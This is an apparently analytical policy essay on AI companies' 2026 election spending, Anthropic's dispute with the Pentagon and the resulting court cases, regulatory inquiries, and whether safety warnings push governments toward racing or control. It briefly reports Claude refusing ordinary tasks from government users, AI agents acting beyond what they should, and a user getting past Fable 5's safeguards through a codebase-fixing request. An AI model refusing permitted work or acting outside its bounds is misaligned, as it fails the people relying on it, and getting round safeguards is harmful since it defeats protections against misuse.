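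| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

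Most of these sums come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Graham, Buckhout, Evans and Marques were all Republicans in a year when their party lost Senate seats in Kansas and Texas. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, agrees that the safety groups won big. But most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The pattern fits a national swing to the Democrats better than a contest over AI.

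Win rates can mislead, because a group can raise its own by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. A spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million was spent on the losing side.

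Few voters chose a candidate because of AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the issue that would most decide their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% named AI as the country's most important problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) concluded in *Was this the AI election?* that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI.

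AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politicians win by "stitching together intense voters", so a small group that cares a great deal can matter. That is true of gun owners, who have voted on gun policy for decades, but voters worried about AI have no such record yet.

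Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role and says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one separates these everyday concerns from the danger that safety-focused developers warn about. People vote on their electricity bills and on what gets built near their homes, and AI affects both.

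### Does campaign money work?

The effect of campaign spending on votes is hard to measure because candidates spend more when they are in trouble, as interest groups do in lobbying. Gary Jacobson showed in 1978 that the more House members spent on re-election, the worse they did, since those in the most danger spent the most. Steven Levitt tried to remove this problem in 1994 by comparing pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, was worth about a third of a percentage point of the vote.

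Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and phone calls, and estimated that the average persuasive effect of these contacts in general elections was zero. Campaigns did better in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. If these findings hold, the AI networks were sensible to put most of their money into primaries and would have learned little from the general election, however much they spent.

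Campaign donations do not obviously buy the votes of the politicians who receive them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and congressional votes in 2003. In three cases out of four, contributions had no significant effect or went with less support for the donor's position. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) compared companies whose preferred candidates had barely won with companies whose candidates had barely lost, and found no benefit from backing the winner. These studies mostly concern donations that the law keeps small. A super PAC with $100 million might work differently, by making politicians fear its spending, but there is far less evidence about that.

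Measured effects may also be small because spending by opposing sides cancels out. If $8 million of attack advertising lowers a candidate's support by four points and $8 million in reply wins those points back, the $16 million will appear to have done nothing, even though either side would have lost ground by stopping. Baumgartner and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the weak effect of lobbying money.

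### Anthropic's money, for and against

The argument for Anthropic's gifts to Public First starts with the lack of opposition to Leading the Future, which in late 2025 had more than $100 million and no opponent of any size. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill would have had to weigh the risk of a multimillion-dollar attack that nobody would answer. Public First gave Leading the Future an opponent. By October 2026 Leading the Future had reported no new donations for a quarter, Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million, and Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less from now on.

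Public First's spending can explain only part of this. Hashim and Irwin attribute Brockman's withdrawal to a revolt among OpenAI's own staff. They blame the group's troubles mainly on its support for positions that became untenable after a series of incidents in which AI agents behaved badly. Voters would presumably have reacted to those incidents even without Public First.

The argument against the gifts is that they made AI safety look like one company's cause. Journalists routinely describe Public First as Anthropic-backed, and White calls its side the "Anthropic-backed, self-described 'AI safety' faction of AI money". Earle reported the $40 million alongside lawmakers' suspicion that Anthropic was making a "disguised power grab". A candidate who accepts Public First's help now has to answer questions about Anthropic as well as AI regulation, and a campaigner who has never dealt with the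 company may have to say so.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the condition on its gifts shows restraint, but few people who see an advertisement will know about it. If Sledge's account is right, the company's approach was unwise, though not cynical, because it took most of the blame for election spending while forbidding the use of its own money for that purpose.

The balance between the two arguments shifted during the year. When Public First started, there was no other large fund on its side. By October the Guardrails Alliance had announced $1.65 million in new donations, and another safety group, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Some of the safety money came from employees of OpenAI. These sums are smaller than Anthropic's, but they don't carry its commercial interest. Each one makes another gift from Anthropic a little less necessary, while the damage from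 association with the company stays the same. I find the case for the first $20 million reasonable and the case for the second $20 million much weaker.

### What the audience wants

Many of the voters the issue has drawn in want something other than the testing and blocking powers Anthropic asked for. The ballot measures were about data centres, which Anthropic needs in large numbers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, called during the campaign for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves. Hashim thinks the new Congress may consider strict liability for developers or a moratorium on data centres, as well as tougher testing than the leading House bill would require.

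Anthropic did not create most of this opposition, since electricity prices and fear for jobs would have made data centres unpopular without Amodei's warnings. But after telling the public for years that AI may be catastrophic, the company cannot easily object when a senator believes it and proposes a halt. This fits Schattschneider's argument that drawing more people into a conflict can change its outcome.

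Losing control may be welcome to people who care more about the danger than about Anthropic, because an aroused public could get a stronger law than the one the company drafted, though it could also get a worse one. A moratorium on data centres, for example, would slow both safe and unsafe AI work in the United States without making anyone test models more carefully. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the winning party to divide over what to demand, because very different kinds of Democrats won and voters will judge them on whether AI policy changes daily life. Frontier safety laws seldom make a difference that voters would notice, because their purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

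Anthropic is preparing for the next presidential race. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, reports that the company advertised for someone to brief candidates of both parties and their advisers "on equal terms", beginning well before the voting. Bruce Freed, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Political Accountability, said he had not seen a company set up anything so formal, and saw it as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, considered it an early start on building relations with whoever becomes president in 2029.

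The briefings could resemble IBM's past practice of offering expertise to everyone without giving money to anyone. Forlini reports, however, that the same team will run Anthropic's political funding programme. A candidate who attends a neutral briefing on AI policy will know that the people giving it also help decide where the company's money goes.

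## Retaliation, government contracts and legal exposure

Government officials, unlike candidates, can cancel a company's contracts, restrict its exports or open an investigation into it. A company that becomes identified with one side gives the other side a reason to use those powers. Anthropic quarreled publicly with a White House adviser in October 2025 and faced a government-wide ban in February 2026. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether its public advocacy was the reason for the ban.

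### How Anthropic acquired a side

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture and, Axios reported, of choosing to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei answered by listing things the company and the president agreed on. He noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, sold Claude to federal agencies for $1, hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and put senior former Trump officials on its advisory council. He said it had opposed only one provision of the president's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws.

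The list did not change the company's reputation. By February Trump was calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and in April Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* linked to a story about the company's "Democratic ties". Choosing its own positions and staff did not let Anthropic control which party people associated it with.

### The contract and its two exceptions

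US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar ones.

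Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor switch the model off.

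In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on certain kinds of surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

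The emails between Amodei and Michael stayed polite, but the dispute reached the newspapers in January. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that called for firm limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies. Reporters relied on unnamed sources, and each negotiator complained about the coverage, so even a company that wanted to keep the talks private might have failed to do so.

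Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

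Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying the company could not agree "in good conscience". The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

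### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic. One, from 2010, covers the military's most sensitive computer systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology bought by any agency. The laws have different review procedures, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

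In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while she considered the case. In Washington, D.C., three appeals judges declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings, on August 27 and September 25, matched the early ones.

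| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 military procurement law | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and one designation | The other designation |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
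| Anthropic's chance to respond | None beforehand, which was unlawful | Afterwards, which was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The government won, 2 to 1 |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin thought that a company arguing openly over contract terms could not be an "adversary" plotting sabotage. The 2018 act does not require an adversary. It covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, and the appeals judges decided that a supplier that builds its own restrictions into a model can fit that description.

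Before it won, the government stressed the same point to the appeals court, saying that the two designations had "different scopes, and different agency processes" (MLex, 2026). The 2018 act lets an agency delay giving notice in an urgent case, and the majority accepted that Anthropic had a fair opportunity to answer afterwards. Under the older law, the Pentagon had taken its risk assessment from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, although its own regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

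The courts also disagreed about what had happened. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on two events. Claude had refused tasks from government users, and a dispute had arisen during an overseas military operation over whether Anthropic's terms permitted Claude's use. Lin considered what appear to be the same events and saw little cause for concern. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

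Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, also quoted Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude, including Amodei's remark that its training gives it an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but to judges considering a weapons supplier, it was evidence that the company's values might affect what the product would do. Opponents are likely to quote a developer's public explanations of its safety methods.

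The judges did not split entirely along party lines. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the Washington majority, but the dissenter, Karen Henderson, was also a Republican appointee. She thought the 2018 act did not authorise what Hegseth had done, so she did not reach the free speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

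Lin's ruling therefore did not free Anthropic from the label. On September 3 Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

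Anthropic has a reasonable chance of a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. If the full court accepts that argument, it could throw out the designation without deciding whether the government retaliated against speech.

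### Speech or a refused term

Katsas and Lin each based their reasoning on the order of events. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay, and the Pentagon acted only once the deadline for accepting its terms had passed. Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

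Lin pointed out that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for years without worrying anyone at the Pentagon. Nobody there recorded a doubt about the company's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had risen partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found they had not proved it.

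The main change on the contract side came on January 9, when Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. After that, any supplier that insisted on its own limits would end up in a dispute, even if it had stayed quiet in public. Anthropic had kept a good relationship with the Pentagon through more than a year of public advocacy, and it still had the contract after Sacks attacked it in October 2025. Its refusal to give up its limits therefore best explains why it lost the Pentagon's business.

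Anthropic's refusal explains only part of its punishment. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Trump's order also covered the Treasury, the personnel office and the housing finance regulator, which had no plans for autonomous weapons. Government lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Officials probably went that far because Anthropic had defied them in public and they wanted other companies to notice.

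The evidence for this second point is weaker, because it rests on one case and on what officials wrote in anger. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal cannot have prompted it, although the January essay and the press coverage might have.

Defenders of the designation accept that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, writes (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Thayer objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over its lawful uses. His objection is serious, since a commander cannot pause an operation to ask a company what its contract means. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested something close to that, with the Pentagon calling for permission whenever it needed an exception. But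 the objection supports choosing another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, criticised the officials' "flimsy" allegations and hostile posts (Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*).

A company that sells nothing to the government avoids this kind of dispute, but it also has no chance to refuse the government's terms. While its contract lasted, Anthropic kept two limits on how the US military could use one of the best AI models, which is a more direct influence on AI outcomes than most of the company's lobbying has had. A company with no federal sales could still lose business through a ban like Hegseth's, which, had it stood, would have applied to any Anthropic customer that worked for the military.

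### What the other suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

Sam Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These sound like the limits Anthropic had lost its contract over, but OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more, because it thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

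OpenAI's approach had some merit because it kept the company in a role inside the Pentagon, where it could supply safeguards and its own cleared engineers. If every careful developer had refused, the work would have gone to the least careful one. After criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance. Anthropic's public stand may have made that improvement easier to get, since the Pentagon had strong reason to avoid losing a second supplier in a week, but nobody outside the talks can check this.

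Anthropic's position appealed to people at its competitors. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's deal. Customers also reacted, pushing the Claude app to first place in Apple's US store that weekend. The downloads are poor evidence of lasting support, but they mean the dispute brought Anthropic some commercial benefit.

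### What Anthropic lost and kept

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of August. The larger threat was losing business from other customers. More than a hundred companies asked Anthropic what the label meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

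Most of that loss did not happen. Lin's order in March suspended the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott. The Justice Department also described the designation under the 2010 law much more narrowly than Hegseth had. It told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic's revenue kept growing even though the designation under the 2018 act stayed in force. The company could withstand the consequences of its refusal because it had a court order and a product in great demand. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might have gone out of business before a judge ruled.

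Anthropic also gained allies. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs supporting it in Washington. CCIA, the trade group that had fought the Microsoft settlement, filed jointly with other industry associations whose members feared the same treatment. This fits Schattschneider's argument that the losing side in a conflict tries to widen it. A supplier that had negotiated privately would have had to explain its position to these groups from the beginning. However, their support did not persuade the majority of the appeals judges.

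Those associations' fears suggest that the harm extends beyond Anthropic. Lin thought the government had meant to make an example of the company. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued in its petition that the appeals ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other developers have concluded that they should keep quiet about military uses of AI, Anthropic's stand may have made the next refusal less likely, even though it won a good deal of sympathy.

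Soon after the designation, Anthropic expanded in Washington, much as Microsoft had done after the antitrust suit. It planned to triple its policy team and open a permanent office, with registered lobbyists from both parties (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*). But its technology seems to have been its most useful asset. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview, and Amodei and White House staff discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency and NASA began using the model, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. She noted that this was odd for a company the government had called a threat to national security.

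On September 29, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei was at the White House with Trump, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives. The visit shows that a company can fight an administration in court and still get a meeting, but it is weaker evidence of influence. According to Forlini, the executives signed an accord that committed them to regulate themselves, while Amodei had spent the summer asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The accord was closer to Trump's policy than to Anthropic's.

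### Investigators and private plaintiffs

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

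There is little evidence that the inquiry was further retaliation. OpenAI, which had stayed on much better terms with the administration, also received a subpoena. Both companies had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents did things they should not have done, and a regulator from any party might have asked about those.

The commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes a safety promise and does not keep it may have deceived its customers. Federal law does not require Anthropic to publish a scaling policy, but it does allow penalties for misleading people about one. Anthropic has published more promises than most companies, and in February it loosened some of the best known. The commission would have less basis for a case against a competitor that promised nothing. This legal risk is a disadvantage of making commitments in public, though it also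 gives them some force.

Private groups have also used the companies' statements against them. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which includes xAI, in San Francisco. Citing California's law on unfair business practices, they asked the court to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The complaint quotes the companies' leaders warning that the technology could threaten humanity.

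Such warnings help a plaintiff because they suggest that the company knew of the danger and carried on. If an AI system ever causes a disaster, lawyers for the victims will quote Amodei's essays. Silence also carries legal risks. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks to its business, as Anthropic had to do before its November share sale. A jury would probably think worse of a company that hid a known danger than of one that had spoken up.

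If outspokenness were the main cause of legal trouble, the companies that say least about danger should have had the least of it.

| Company | Pentagon | Trade commission inquiry | Nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Designated a supply-chain risk | Subpoena and demands for testimony | Sued |
| OpenAI | New agreement | Subpoena | Sued |
| Google | No designation | Not publicly named | Sued |
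| Meta | No designation | Not publicly named | Sued |
| xAI | Accepted all lawful uses | Not publicly named | Sued |
| Safe Superintelligence | No known contract | Not publicly named | Not sued |

The nonprofits sued Meta along with Anthropic, although Meta has rarely warned of catastrophe and has lobbied against many AI rules. They seem to have chosen the companies for building the largest models, not for what they had said. The trade commission's inquiry fits either explanation, because the two companies it is known to have subpoenaed often talk about danger and also have very many users.

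Safe Superintelligence has avoided all three kinds of trouble. It has also released no product, so it has no consumers to protect and no model for an agency to buy or ban. Its quietness may have helped, but there is no way to separate that effect from the effect of having nothing to sell. Quiet distance will face a harder test if the company releases a powerful model and officials who have never met its leaders want to know what it will permit the military to do.

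## How warnings change the government's own role in AI

Officials who come to believe that AI is powerful can regulate it, buy it, race other countries to build it, or take control of the companies that make it. A safety-focused developer that warns a government about AI usually wants regulation, but officials choose the response and can combine several.

### The argument for saying less

A developer therefore has a reason, apart from its reputation, to keep its distance. When it warns officials that AI is dangerous, it also tells them that AI is strategically valuable. On this argument, governments act more readily on strategic value than on danger. Once a government takes charge of development, the company that gave the warning loses its say over how carefully anyone builds AI. If all of this is right, a company that warns about AI can hasten the outcome it fears.

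Amodei's writing shows how hard it is to describe AI's danger without also describing its value. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was likely to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". He compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He was arguing for a coalition of democracies with strong safeguards, but a defence minister in any country could read the passage as a reason to build such AI first.

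Technical findings have the same double meaning. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Anthropic disclosed on November 30, 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards designed for the coming decades. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. An intelligence agency could also learn from the disclosure that AI helps break codes.

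There is good evidence that governments respond to strategic value. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. President Trump's 2025 AI strategy is titled "Winning the Race", and a House subcommittee used it in January 2026 to plan legislation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). But governments that see strategic value in AI do not always ignore its dangers. In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden told agencies both to lead in safe AI development and to use AI for national security, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*.

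Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a theoretical reason to fear such races in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to catch up by cutting precautions.

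### What state control could look like

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run some form of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle the technology or protect it from foreign spies. He imagined something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which companies do the work and the government directs it, than to soldiers seizing the laboratories.

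Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), also thought outright government ownership unlikely. They expected officials to add controls one at a time, such as security rules, contracts and limits on who may use a model. A company under such controls still employs its researchers and may keep some influence over safety, so "displace" is too strong a word. But it might lose the power to refuse government demands, which Anthropic was defending in its dispute with the Pentagon.

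State control might also make AI safer. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that a single project would end the race among Western companies, which could then take more care, though its effect on the race with China is unclear. They tentatively concluded that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate enormous power in very few hands. Katzke and Gideon Futerman added in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI could give one country a decisive advantage, racing for it would also risk war, since rivals would have reason to stop the leader. Someone who fears careless companies more than powerful governments could accept this analysis and still prefer one state project.

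### Would governments notice anyway?

The usual reply to the argument for distance is that governments will learn about powerful AI whether or not a company tells them. Nuclear history partly supports both sides. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany did not build one, but the United States did. In 1945 Szilard, who had helped start the American project but could not control it, organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering terms of surrender. It did not reach Truman in time.

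The American effort to build an atomic bomb became urgent only in 1941, after a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Physicists in several countries had seen the possibility soon after the discovery of fission, so Szilard's silence would probably have delayed the project by months at most.

AI is harder to hide than fission research was, because companies sell it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026 and that its makers let anyone download it. After that, no American company could have kept governments ignorant of what AI could do.

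If officials would have noticed anyway, the company's warning did less good as well as less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning raises the chance of a good safety law from 20% to 30% and the chance of a reckless state project from 10% to 15%. The warning is then worth giving only if the project would do less than twice as much harm as the law would do good. If officials would have learned most of it anyway, the increases might shrink to 2 points and 1 point, but the ratio, and so the condition for giving the warning, would stay the same.

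The reply helps the case for engagement only if a company teaches officials more about AI's dangers than about its value. That is plausible, because armies and spy agencies look for military advantages as part of their job, whereas few officials were studying how an AI system might escape control before developers raised it. If the warning raised the chance of a good law by 10 points and the chance of a reckless project by only 1, it would be worth giving unless the project would do more than ten times as much harm as the law would do good. A company can improve these odds by describing specific failures and leaving out the comparisons with Marines.

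### From mockery to review

The Trump administration began by dismissing the idea that AI was dangerous. Trump revoked Biden's safety-testing order on his first day back in office. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June the administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

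Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how the government's role in AI changed in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials saw it as a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and other officials were trying to give more agencies access.

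On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Center early access to their models. The administration was by then considering a formal order on reviewing models before release, but Trump called off a signing planned for May 21. He told reporters that the country was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). According to EY, White House officials and industry had also raised concerns about the draft's effect on innovation. Trump signed a voluntary version without ceremony soon afterwards.

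The government's main actions that year covered nearly every response a warning could produce.

| 2026 | Action | Response | Likeliest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Agencies use Mythos Preview | Buying | Its skill at finding software flaws |
| May | Early access to models from three companies | Review | Mythos Preview |
| May | Trump cancels the signing of a review order | Racing | Fear of losing the lead over China |
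| Around June 1 | Trump signs a voluntary review order | Review | Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | Export controls on two Claude models | Control | A reported way around safeguards |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Self-regulation | A run of AI safety failures |

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, later went through the voluntary review. Under the administration's framework, officials may get up to 30 days with a model before release. Altman stressed that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what would make them object. Platformer reports a fear that officials could use such reviews to punish models they think "woke"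 or to extract favours, and secret criteria would make that harder to detect.

### The order against Fable 5

The government showed that it could restrict access to AI models as well as review them. On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order applied at once and it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

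Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that businesses could be exposed even if no one logs in to Claude, because their own software might send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It understood that somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company considered the flaws minor and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. In a later statement reproduced by MLex, it traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Cyber Security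 News (2026) reports that National Security Agency reviewers had also raised concerns, and that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Lutnick could have meant security fixes or something more political.

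Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make the evidence sound weak. But within 18 days the government restored a model it had called a security risk, which suggests that either the problem was fixable or officials had overreacted. Anthropic had also tested the safeguards with the US government for weeks before release, but it still received the order.

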